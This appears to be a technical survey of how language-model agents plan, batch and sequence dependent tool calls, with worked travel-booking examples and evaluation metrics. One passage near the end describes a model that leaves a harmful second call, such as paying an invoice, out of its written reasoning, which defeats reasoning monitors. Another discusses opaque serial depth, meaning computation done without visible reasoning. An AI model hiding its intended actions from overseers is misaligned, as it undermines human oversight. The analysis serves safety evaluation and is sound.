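LLMCompiler starts each tool call as soon as the results it needs are available, even if other calls in the previous layer are still running. Suppose a user asks for the populations of the capitals of France and Germany. An agent that works layer by layer has to find both capitals before it searches for either population. LLMCompiler can look up the population of Paris while the search for Germany's capital is still running.

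Sorting the calls into batches doesn't take a language model, so the batches will be sensible as long as the model lists the right calls and draws the right arrows between them. If it leaves out the arrows into the booking, the booking runs in the first batch. A graph that records only what each call needs can also miss the interference that Graphplan checks for. For example, deleting a file doesn't need anything from reading it, so both calls would land in the same batch.

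Models have often drawn these graphs badly. Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, generated requests whose tools feed one another through differently named fields, and added irrelevant tools to the prompt. The best result was 24% of graphs entirely correct, from GPT-4o with three worked examples, and Claude 4 reached 23%. Current models are much newer than these. Lu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an existing reward for tool use. It got 61% of individual steps right but not one complete graph. They conclude that it lacked a coherent overview of the task. However, if a graph had eight steps and the model got each one right 61% of the time independently, it would complete only

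$$0.61^8 \approx 2\%$$

of graphs, so ordinary errors on single steps could account for most of the failure.

### Rewarding a plan and the calls that follow it

LLMCompiler gets its plans by prompting a model. In *GAP*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used about 7,000 examples generated with GPT-4o to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write a dependency graph. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On four sets of multi-step questions, GAP averaged 0.9 points more than the best earlier system of its size.

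Unlike LLMCompiler, GAP has the model write the graph first and then the calls for each layer. The calls can therefore differ from the plan, and the reward would not penalise a mismatch if the answer was right.

ParaAgent rewards the plan as well. Its model, based on Qwen3-4B, alternates between searching a large library for tools and using the ones it finds. Before using them, it writes a plan that lists the tools, their dependencies and the order of the layers. Training scores each such phase with four checks.

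| Check | Weight | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.1 | The search returned every tool in the plan; otherwise the whole phase scores 0 |
| Dependencies | 0.2 | The plan declares every required dependency and no unsupported one |
| Order | 0.2 | The plan places each tool after the ones it requires |
| Calls | 0.5 | The share of planned tools that run successfully after the tools they require have succeeded in an earlier turn |

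The invented parcel tools show how the last check works. In the version where `veskin` needs the crate number from `tamber`, suppose the model writes a perfect plan and then sends `tamber`, `ollick` and `veskin` together. Only the first two earn credit, so the phase scores

$$0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.83$$

If the model had waited for the crate number, it would have scored 1. The reward therefore distinguishes a plan that the model follows from one that it only writes. Training then multiplies the score by a rating of the final answer's quality, from 0 to 1, so a plan that leads to a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.

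To decide which dependencies are correct, Yue and colleagues had three language models vote on pairs of tools from a library of 50,011, with a fourth to break ties. This produced 43,087 required dependencies and 104,416 optional ones. But a dependency can also come from the request. Booking a flight doesn't usually require a weather report, so the models might well have recorded no link between the two tools. In that case, if a request made the choice of city depend on the weather, a plan that correctly waited for the report before booking would fail the dependency check and score 0.8. A plan that declared no dependencies and immediately booked a guessed city would score 1, and only multiplying by answer quality could correct this.

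Yue and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time.

| Training reward | ToolBench tasks completed | API-Bank tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% | 3.76 |
| Without the phase score | 44.6% | 18% | 3.52 |
| Without multiplying by answer quality | 40.6% | 20% | 3.43 |
| Without the score for format and for writing plans when required | 44.2% | 14% | 3.84 |

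The ToolBench results are more reliable because that test has 765 tasks. This part of API-Bank has only 50, so its drop from 24% to 18% is a difference of three tasks. Without the phase score, the model completed fewer tasks and took fewer turns. Yue and colleagues suggest it may have been sending dependent calls before their inputs were ready. That would explain both changes, but a direct count of premature calls would be better evidence. When Yue and colleagues stopped multiplying by answer quality, the model could earn points for tidy plans that left out a tool the task needed.

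The comparison shows that it helps to reward good plans and the calls that carry them out. It doesn't isolate the effect of writing a plan, because all four versions still write plans.

### Plans with branches

A dependency graph fixes the set of calls in advance and leaves only some of their arguments open. That is enough for the flight request but not for "Check the weather in Paris and, only if it's raining there, in Tokyo", where the Paris result determines whether the second call should happen at all. A program can express this with a branch. In systems such as CodeAct, which Lu and colleagues describe, the model writes code in which each use of a tool is a function call. For the flight request, it could write this in a single turn:

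```
paris = get_weather("Paris")
tokyo = get_weather("Tokyo")
if paris.temperature > tokyo.temperature:
    book_flight("Paris")
else:
    book_flight("Tokyo")
```

The model writes a complete conditional plan, including both bookings, before it knows either temperature. It doesn't have to guess which booking to make, because the program compares the temperatures when it runs. Only three of the four tool calls in the text will run.

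Branches work only for results the model can predict and the program can test. Kim and colleagues suggest preparing simple either-or branches in advance. For more complex cases, their system sends the results back to the planner, which writes a new set of tasks.

Researchers can also examine an early choice in a program that may depend on a later step, much as "a" or "an" depends on the word that follows. The name `paris` is useful because a later line refers to it. If the user only wanted to know the weather, the first line could print it. Researchers could suppress a representation of the booking before the model writes anything and see whether the model stops storing the result under a name. Programmers store results out of habit, so researchers would need to compare this with requests where nothing uses the result later.

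### A full plan or one step at a time

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They gave four models about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or in Wikipedia. In one condition, they prompted the model to write the entire plan, with references such as `$0` for results that weren't available yet. In the other, they prompted it for one action at a time. Everything else was the same, including the tools and ten worked examples. The full-plan agent wrote a new plan only when a call failed.

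Full plans and single steps gave similar accuracy, differing by less than four percentage points in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The largest advantage for full plans was 17.2 points, with Gemini 3 Flash on one set of database questions, and the largest for single steps was 9.8 points, with Qwen3-235B on combined Wikipedia questions. Working step by step used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model had to process its instructions and tool definitions again before each action. With a full plan, GPT-5-mini produced fewer output tokens, but the other three models produced more.

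Otani and colleagues found that step-by-step agents had no consistent advantage in handling long chains of dependencies or unreliable tools. Gemini 3 Flash often got stuck when it worked one step at a time. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated an identical call in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. The researchers suspect that having to write out the remaining steps pushes the model to change its approach after a failure.

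These models could evidently write a workable set of dependent calls without seeing any results, at least for well-defined questions about stable sources. In a more exploratory task, such as finding out why a website is down, the first result may change what is worth checking next. The experiment also didn't compare full plans with ordinary batches, because the step-by-step agent could make only one call at a time.

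### Whether the calls follow the text

A model can write that it will call a tool and then fail to do so. In part of their When2Tool experiments, Sun and colleagues told models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Both models described the calls they were going to make but almost never produced a valid one. The instruction had a milder effect on Qwen3-14B, making its cuts in tool use on easy tasks less harmful. The Llama failures may have more to do with switching from prose to the call format than with planning.

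When the calls do match the plan, the model may have used the plan, or it may have ignored it and worked out the same calls again from the request. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model to judge how much of a declared plan an agent carries out, separately from whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. This is useful for finding plans that agents abandon, but a high score can't show that the plan influenced the calls.

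Changing the text is more informative. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked small Qwen models to archive the unlocked log files in a folder without touching the locked ones. From time to time, a background program switched a file between locked and unlocked and announced which file it had changed, but not its new state. Of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file, 22.8% were on locked files when it didn't reason, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command.

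The next experiment swapped the reasoning between paired histories that differed in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the version where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With that same reasoning and a file that really was unlocked, it moved the file in 45. So the command depended mainly on the reasoning, even when the history in the same prompt contradicted it. The newer Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test, but swapping its reasoning made little difference in a harder test where the file's lock status had changed since the start.

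Coding agents also follow written plans, though less strictly. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of an agent given different versions of a plan in its instructions. Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan and improved results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, which suggests that the agent was not ignoring it. Without a plan, the agent fell back on routines learned in training.

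The swap experiment would be easy to adapt to a batch. In the request for a flight to the warmer city and a hotel in the larger one, the flight booking has to wait for the two lookups, but the hotel booking can go out with them. Researchers could insert a written plan to book the flight to Tokyo at once and hold back the hotel booking. If the model then sends the flight booking with the lookups, the plan has overridden the request. If it sends the hotel booking instead, it has worked out the dependencies again or is following some other cue. The experiment requires only a way to insert text before the calls, whereas patching a hidden state requires access to the model's internals.

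### What fades after the first action

A plan may affect the first call but not the tenth. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied this with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to list the physical steps it would take. They then made two versions of each run. Version A kept the question and the plan. Version B left both out but replayed the same actions and observations. Just before each action, they compared the hidden states in the two versions:

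$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The contrast is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Averaged over 15 layers, it fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second.

The measure shows only how much having the whole exchange in the prompt changes the hidden state at a given moment. It can't show that the model had forgotten most of its plan. After the first action, version B contains a thought and an action that the model wrote while the plan was in its prompt. If the plan began with going to the fridge, version B now shows the agent going to the fridge. The two versions therefore become more alike partly because the plan has already shaped the text they share. The first contrast may also be large for reasons unrelated to the plan's content, since the versions differ in length and in their latest message.

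The pattern isn't universal either. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before each action, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

Mehta and Datta also tested an agent that actually lost its history. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history and 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the last four messages. When it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7%. The plan evidently didn't make up for the missing observations and results. One reason may be that plans go out of date. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, earlier notes helped a model that wasn't currently reasoning, until an announcement made a note wrong. Qwen3-8B then moved a newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases.

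This problem is less likely with a plan for a single batch, because no new results arrive between its calls. When a plan spans several turns, the agent can reduce the risk by leaving some of it undecided, such as the destination.

### Why more computation could help

There is a structural reason why writing things down might help with dependencies. In a standard model with $L$ layers, a chain of computation can pass through at most $L$ layers before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. The model then feeds that token back in at the bottom, so with $n$ tokens written along the way, a chain can pass through up to

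$$(n + 1) \times L$$

layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this idea into a measure. "Opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written reasoning, and they calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that their version of the measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly across open models in recent years.

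This limit rules out latent planning only if three conditions hold. First, the steps must depend on one another, with no shortcut that does them in parallel or recalls the answer from training. Second, the model must have no way to carry hidden states from the top of the network back to the bottom except by writing tokens. Third, the plan must need more steps than the layers can do, and it is far from clear that a flight that depends on two lookups does. An upper limit also doesn't show how much of the available depth a model uses. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect written reasoning to matter for long chains of dependencies, but no reason to think that a model can't plan the Paris and Tokyo batch silently.

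The extra tokens also have to carry information. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the same number of dots, 47% of its attempts broke a lock, compared with 49% with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Dots supplied in advance can't carry anything the model has worked out. The text of a tool call may carry little more, since most of its tokens are predictable from the format.

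Another way to add computation is to run the same layers several times before each token. Popescu and colleagues tested such "looped" models on tool calling. The smaller of their two Ouro models has 24 layers and can run them up to four times, for a total of 96 layers in sequence with no added parameters. They also fine-tuned ordinary 1-billion-parameter models and looped versions converted by other researchers on the same examples, then compared them. Looping raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on parallel requests in BFCL from 14.0% to 31.0%, and OLMo-2-1B's from 14.5% to 26.5%. On simple requests, OLMo lost about four points, but Llama gained almost 14, so Llama's improvement wasn't specific to parallel requests.

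The cleanest test varies only the number of loops in one trained model. Scores on NESTFUL, where later calls use earlier results, generally rose with more loops, then levelled off. In one example, the smaller Ouro model had to turn a list of numbers into text and then normalise the text. With one loop, it called a nonexistent tool and left out the second call. With two, it wrote both calls but got the first tool and the reference between them wrong. With three, both calls and the reference were correct.

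Extra depth therefore seems to help models write dependent calls, but we can't tell from this when the models plan those calls. The loops run before every token, including those of the second call, so they could improve a decision the model makes only when it reaches that call. Depth alone isn't enough, since before fine-tuning the larger Ouro model got 80.5% of simple requests right but only 2.0% of parallel ones.

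### Planning the plan

Whether a model plans a batch during generation partly depends on which tokens we count. If it writes out the dependencies, considers sending the booking early, rejects the idea and then makes the two lookups, it has done something close to classical planning while generating tokens. If changing that text also changes the calls, the text works as a plan in the modest sense taken from Bratman, because it constrains what the model does later. For those calls, we can use the written plan to tell whether the model planned the batch during generation.

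But the model also has to generate the plan, so the three accounts of the batch apply to the plan's lines too. For example, when the model writes the line for the Paris lookup, it may or may not already represent the booking it will write three lines later.

The written plan is at least a better place to test whether a model plans its calls in advance. Reasoning often opens with a summary, such as "This takes two lookups and then a booking", which commits the model to a number of lookups before it writes any of them. Researchers could patch the hidden state just before "two" and see whether both the number and the later list of lookups change. If the model writes the summary unprompted, they also avoid the risk that asking for a plan creates the one they are trying to detect.

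## What this changes in evaluating agents

Evaluators usually score an agent on whether it finishes its tasks, and most limit how many turns it can take. An agent that batches its calls needs fewer turns, so it can score higher than an agent that plans equally well but sends one call at a time.

### Six calls and a limit of four turns

Suppose a user wants a flight to the warmest of Paris, Tokyo and Rome, a hotel there for the night the flight lands, and a taxi to the airport in time for departure. The agent needs six calls, which fall into three layers:

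```
layer 1: weather in Paris, weather in Tokyo, weather in Rome
layer 2: flight            (needs all three temperatures)
layer 3: hotel, taxi       (both need the flight's times)
```

An agent that makes one call per turn takes six turns. If the limit is four, it runs out just after booking the flight and fails the task. An agent that sends each layer as a batch needs three turns, or four if the final reply counts as one, so it finishes. Both agents could be the same model, which would then score 90% with batching on and 0% with it off if it completes 90% of such tasks when it has enough turns.

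Batching also saves time. Say the model takes 3 seconds to start each turn and 1 second to write each call, and every tool takes 2 seconds to run. Leaving out the final reply, the totals are

$$\text{one at a time: } 6 \times 3 + 6 \times 1 + 6 \times 2 = 36 \text{ seconds}$$

$$\text{in batches: } 3 \times 3 + 6 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 21 \text{ seconds}$$

The model writes the same six calls either way, so the saving comes entirely from starting fewer turns and running tools side by side.

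*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of plans for teams of agents, divides the shortest time the dependencies allow by the time the plan takes, and caps the result at 1. The slower agent here scores 21/36, or 0.58, by that measure. An agent that sent all six calls at once would score 1 even though it guessed the destination and the dates. *OrchBench* averages the ratio with scores for quality and token use, which makes such a plan less attractive.

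### Varying the number of calls per turn

Lin and colleagues varied the number of tool calls per turn in a web-research agent. They ran GPT-5 on the first 100 tasks of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Before each turn, they inserted a user message requiring the model to make $m$ or $m+1$ calls if it made any. The model followed these repeated messages more reliably than a single instruction at the start. The table gives the accuracy, with the average number of turns in brackets.

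| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | Limit of 25 turns | Limit of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (9.7) | 55% (20.3) | 66% (45.7) |
| 3 | 48% (9.2) | 68% (16.0) | 68% (23.8) |
| 8 | 56% (10.0) | 67% (13.4) | 63% (15.2) |

With a limit of 10 turns, eight calls per turn scored 12 points higher than one. With a limit of 100 turns, eight calls scored slightly lower than one, while three matched the accuracy of one at much lower cost and in much less time. With only 100 tasks, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

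The agents that made more calls per turn also made more calls in total, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching. At the 100-turn limit, agents making one call per turn made about 45 calls per task, and those making three per turn made about 70. When the totals are closer, batching looks worse. Three calls per turn with a limit of 10 turns gave 48% accuracy from roughly 25 to 30 calls, while one call per turn with a limit of 50 turns gave 60% from about 31. The difference may arise because an agent that makes one call at a time can use each result to choose the next call. The 10-turn limit probably also forced the batching agent to answer before it was ready more often.

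Some of the benefit came from making the same request several times, which takes no planning. In a task about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, a tool failed to read a PDF, and the model summarising it made up an answer. The agent that made one call at a time accepted that answer. The batching agent had requested several extractions, and searched again when the answers differed.

In another condition, the model chose between one and four calls per turn, with advice to make more early on. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 74% when the inserted message lowered the number of calls from three to one on a fixed schedule. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can't yet find the best number of calls themselves, but a difference of two tasks in 100 is too small to support this.

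### Limits on turns in other benchmarks

A tight limit on model calls can account for much of the gap in success rates between two ways of acting. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra controlling simulated robots through ordinary tool calls and through code, which can pack several actions into one turn. The model completed 83% of 200 tasks with tool calls and 94% with code. It ran out of model calls in 25 of the 34 failures with tool calls and 7 of the 12 with code. The limit therefore accounts for 18 of the 22 extra failures with tool calls, though some of those runs might have failed anyway.

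Batching calls seems to matter less when the step limit is loose. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and allowed up to 200 steps. Its main results come from agents that could make only one call per step. Allowing parallel calls saved time and tokens but didn't improve success.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, since the models differ in more than batching. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks that involved changing records in a game, a music service and a meeting app. Grok-4.5 made about two calls per turn and used 1.12 million tokens per task, while models that made at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million. But Grok-4.5 was also one of the better models. On 265 of the tasks, it averaged about 30 turns and a success rate of 65%, compared with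 about 10 turns and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A limit of 15 turns would have hurt Grok-4.5 far more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Taking very few turns can mean that an agent is ignoring dependencies. In *TPS-Bench*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that QwQ-32B averaged 1.05 turns of calls on their harder tasks and completed 29% of the work. It often batched calls that depended on one another's results. GLM-4.5 worked almost entirely in sequence, averaging 35 turns, and completed 65%.

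In *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing agents either by their success on a fixed budget or by the resources they use to reach similar success. The unit of the budget matters, because a limit on turns favours agents that batch their calls, while a limit on calls favours agents that react to each result. Users usually care more about time and money than about either count.

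### Measures to keep apart

Evaluators can't tell from a success rate which part of the job an agent got wrong. In their survey of tool use, Xu and colleagues note that agents often fail because they build the wrong dependency graph, even when they choose reasonable tools. The following measures separate dependency errors from poor tool choices.

| Measure | What evaluators count | Claim it can support |
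|---|---|---|
| Correct tools | Calls that name a suitable tool | The model can match requests to tools |
| Correct number | Requests with no missing or extra calls | The model can keep track of the items in a request |
| Correct arguments | Calls with the right values, however worded | The model can find values in the request and in earlier results |
| Dependencies respected | Calls sent only after the results they need | The model tracks dependencies, provided the tools are unfamiliar |
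| Needless serialization | Calls sent later than they could have been | The model recognises independent calls, provided batching is on |
| Revision after a failure | Failed calls repaired without repeating finished work | The model can update what remains to be done |

Full marks on all six wouldn't show that a model planned a batch before writing it, since it could check for dependencies after each call.

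Some benchmarks already score part of this list. *MCP-Bench* (2025) grades how well an agent follows dependencies separately from how efficiently it works. But its efficiency grade combines redundant calls with missed chances to run calls in parallel, and either one is enough for the lowest grade. Readers therefore can't tell from a low grade which problem the agent had.

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) directly counts one kind of violated dependency on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. The violation occurs when a model asks the user for information or permission and, in the same turn, makes a call that needs the answer, such as asking whether to cancel an order while cancelling it. In one trained model, 87.8% of the turns that combined a question with a call had this fault, which appeared in 98 of 100 tasks. A version whose training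 also covered τ²-Bench had no such violations in 800 runs. A language model did the counting, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 118 of 120 calls.

### Precision and recall on the six calls

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PeakBench*, give an exact rule for which calls can run together. If $\mathcal{R}^+$ contains every pair in which the second call needs the first, directly or through a chain of other calls, then the pairs that can run together are

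$$\mathcal{C} = \big\{ \{v_i, v_j\} : (v_i, v_j) \notin \mathcal{R}^+ \text{ and } (v_j, v_i) \notin \mathcal{R}^+ \big\}$$

The six travel calls form 15 pairs. Four of them can run together: the three pairs of weather lookups, and the hotel with the taxi. If $B$ is the set of pairs that an agent put in the same batch, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap \mathcal{C}|}{|B|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

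Precision falls when the agent batches calls that depend on each other, and recall falls when it separates calls that could have gone together.

| Agent's batches | Turns | Pairs batched | Valid pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch per layer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hotel sent early, with the flight | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One call per turn | 6 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 |
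| All six at once | 1 | 15 | 4 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The first two agents take the same number of turns, so counting turns doesn't show that the second had to guess which night to book.

Counting pairs can penalize one mistake twice. The second agent's only mistake was sending the hotel booking too early, but it lost points on both measures because this also separated the booking from the taxi. Perfect recall may also be impossible, because if B needs A and C needs neither, C can share a turn with A or with B but not both. A simpler method is to count how many calls the agent sent too early and how many it sent later than necessary. The second agent sent one of its six calls too early and none later than necessary.

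A late call can be justified, because tools share computing resources. In Chen and colleagues' simulations for *PeakBench*, sending every call as soon as it was ready took 8.6 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 seconds for sending them one at a time. It also doubled their measure of how far, and for how long, the calls exceeded the machine's capacity. If the agent knows about such limits, evaluators should allow for them before counting a delay as needless.

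In the main planning test in *PeakBench*, models write out which steps depend on which. Each model's score combines precision and recall for those dependencies. GPT-5 scored 0.84, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.76 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.66. These scores show how well a model recognises dependencies when asked. Evaluators have to look at a model's calls to find out whether it respects those dependencies when it acts.

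### Valid orders that fail an exact match

The three weather lookups can go in any order, and so can the hotel and the taxi, which gives

$$3! \times 1 \times 2! = 12$$

valid orders for the six calls. A scorer that requires one reference sequence, as NESTFUL's full match does, would accept only one of them. An agent that always chose a valid order at random would pass about 8% of the time.

Requiring an exact match to a reference sequence can also penalize an agent for departing from a usual order of tool calls, because exact matching can't distinguish a usual order from a necessary one. When Yue and colleagues had language models label pairs of tools for ParaAgent, they provided a "soft" label for tools that often run in a particular order but don't need to.

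Froger and colleagues' checker accepts independent changes in any order but requires each change to come after the ones it depends on. It ignores lookups so agents can explore freely. Zheng and colleagues compare only the final state of the database with the correct one. Both methods avoid penalising a valid order, but neither would reliably catch an agent that booked a flight before the temperatures arrived and guessed the right city. Catching that requires a record of when the agent made each call and which results it had by then.

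### Repairing a failed batch

Calls in a batch can fail separately. If the Rome lookup times out, the agent should repeat that one call, keep the other two temperatures and hold back the flight. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) built 10,626 test cases for this kind of repair. In each case, the model receives a partly executed dependency graph and the latest results. It has to explain in writing what went wrong and then correct the graph. The 14 types of error include wrong arguments, redundant calls, calls batched despite a dependency, and independent calls made one after another. In the easier cases the error is from the previous round, while in the harder ones errors have spread across several rounds.

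Guan and colleagues score the structure of the new graph, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. On the easier cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average process score, 69 out of 100, with 79 for diagnosis but only 55 for repair. When the researchers continued from its repaired plans, 95% of the tasks succeeded. GPT-4o mini's average process score was 27 points lower, at 42, but its success rate was less than six points lower, at 89%.

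The process scores are low partly because the instructions told the language model judging most items to be strict by default. One item needs no judge, because it divides the fewest rounds a task requires by the number the agent took, and gives zero if the task fails. In a case about planning a vegetable garden, a call returned nothing because an argument had the wrong type. The agent attributed the empty result to an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow, taking 18 rounds instead of 6, for a score of 0.33. On the easier cases, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.61 on this item and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.36, so the difference in process between them isn't just a product of the judging.

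Batching errors are harder to diagnose than wrong arguments. On the easier cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84 for diagnosing wrong arguments, 74 for needless serialization, 71 for calls batched despite a dependency and 69 for redundant calls. A wrong argument often produces an error message, whereas a redundant call runs normally and leaves little sign of a problem.

*ParaRecover* requires the model to write an explanation and a full graph when it makes a repair. A model that does well on this test could still make poor repairs when it goes straight to its next call without writing these first.

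### Whether success is enough

Users mostly care whether the agent booked the right flight and hotel, so there is a good case for scoring only the outcome. Process scores depend on the evaluator's idea of a good process, which may be wrong. The repeated extractions that exposed the false Virginia Tech answer would lose points under many rubrics. ParaAgent also did worse when its developers rewarded good plans regardless of answer quality.

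The main reason to evaluate how an agent plans its calls, as well as whether it succeeds, is that the planning process helps predict what it will do with unfamiliar tools. Imagine two agents that each complete 90% of a company's travel tasks. One always makes its lookups in the first turn and all its bookings in the second. The other works out from the tool descriptions which calls have to wait. The company then switches to a hotel tool that requires the flight's booking number. The first agent sends both bookings together and has to make up the number, while the second books the flight first and waits for the number. Their earlier success rates didn't show this difference, but a test using invented tools, where some calls depend on the results of others, would have.

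Evaluators could test this reply by measuring how often agents succeed and how well they respect dependencies when using familiar tools, then replacing the tools and seeing which measure better predicts success with the new ones. *ParaRecover* offers some indirect support. After Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer repairs with higher process scores, its task success on the easier cases rose from 91.8% to 94.3%. But the test cases were of the same kind as the training cases, so the result is only weak evidence about performance with new tools.

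This reply justifies testing whether a model tracks dependencies, but not whether it plans the whole batch in advance. Looking further ahead matters more when an early call is hard to undo. If the flight is non-refundable and the hotel tool covers only some cities, the agent should consider both limits before booking the flight.

Planning in advance also matters to evaluators who read a model's reasoning to learn what it is about to do. If a model can settle on a batch of calls without writing it down, its reasoning may include a harmless first call, such as looking up an invoice, but omit a harmful second one, such as paying it. The lack of a written plan would then be weak evidence that the model had no plan. The payment would still appear in the calls, so software that checks every call before running it could stop the payment.

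### A minimum report

Results for an agent are hard to interpret without a few details about how the evaluators ran it. A short report might look like this, with invented values:

```
turn limit    30 turns of calls, plus a final reply
batching      on; the model chose the number (average 2.4 per turn);
              ordinary tool-call format
prompt        full text attached, including messages added each turn
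reasoning     on, medium effort, before every turn
trials        3 per task; average and all-three success both given
```

An evaluation should report its turn limit along with the share of runs that reached it. If many did, the score may depend as much on batching tool calls as on any other ability.

The batching entry should say whether the model, the prompt or the software determined the number of calls. It should also give the format, which can matter more than the choice of model. In tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 98.1% on chained requests with ordinary tool calls but 40.4% with programs, because of trouble with line breaks.

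Evaluators should publish the whole prompt because one sentence in it can raise or lower the number of calls per turn. The prompt also helps readers interpret the reasoning setting, since a model may still write out its reasoning with its thinking mode off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored almost the same on *ParaRecover* with thinking mode on and off, but in both cases the prompt included an instruction to write out an analysis.

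Repeated trials show how dependable an agent is. Zheng and colleagues ran every task three times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of runs, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once, and solved 58.8% all three times. If every task had the same 73.8% chance of success on each run, the last two figures would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.738)^3 \approx 98\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.738^3 \approx 40\%$$

The real figures are closer together, so Kimi-K3 must have been reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others. An evaluator limited to 300 runs will therefore estimate the average more precisely by running 300 tasks once each than by running 100 tasks three times each, but only the repeated runs can show which tasks the agent completes reliably.
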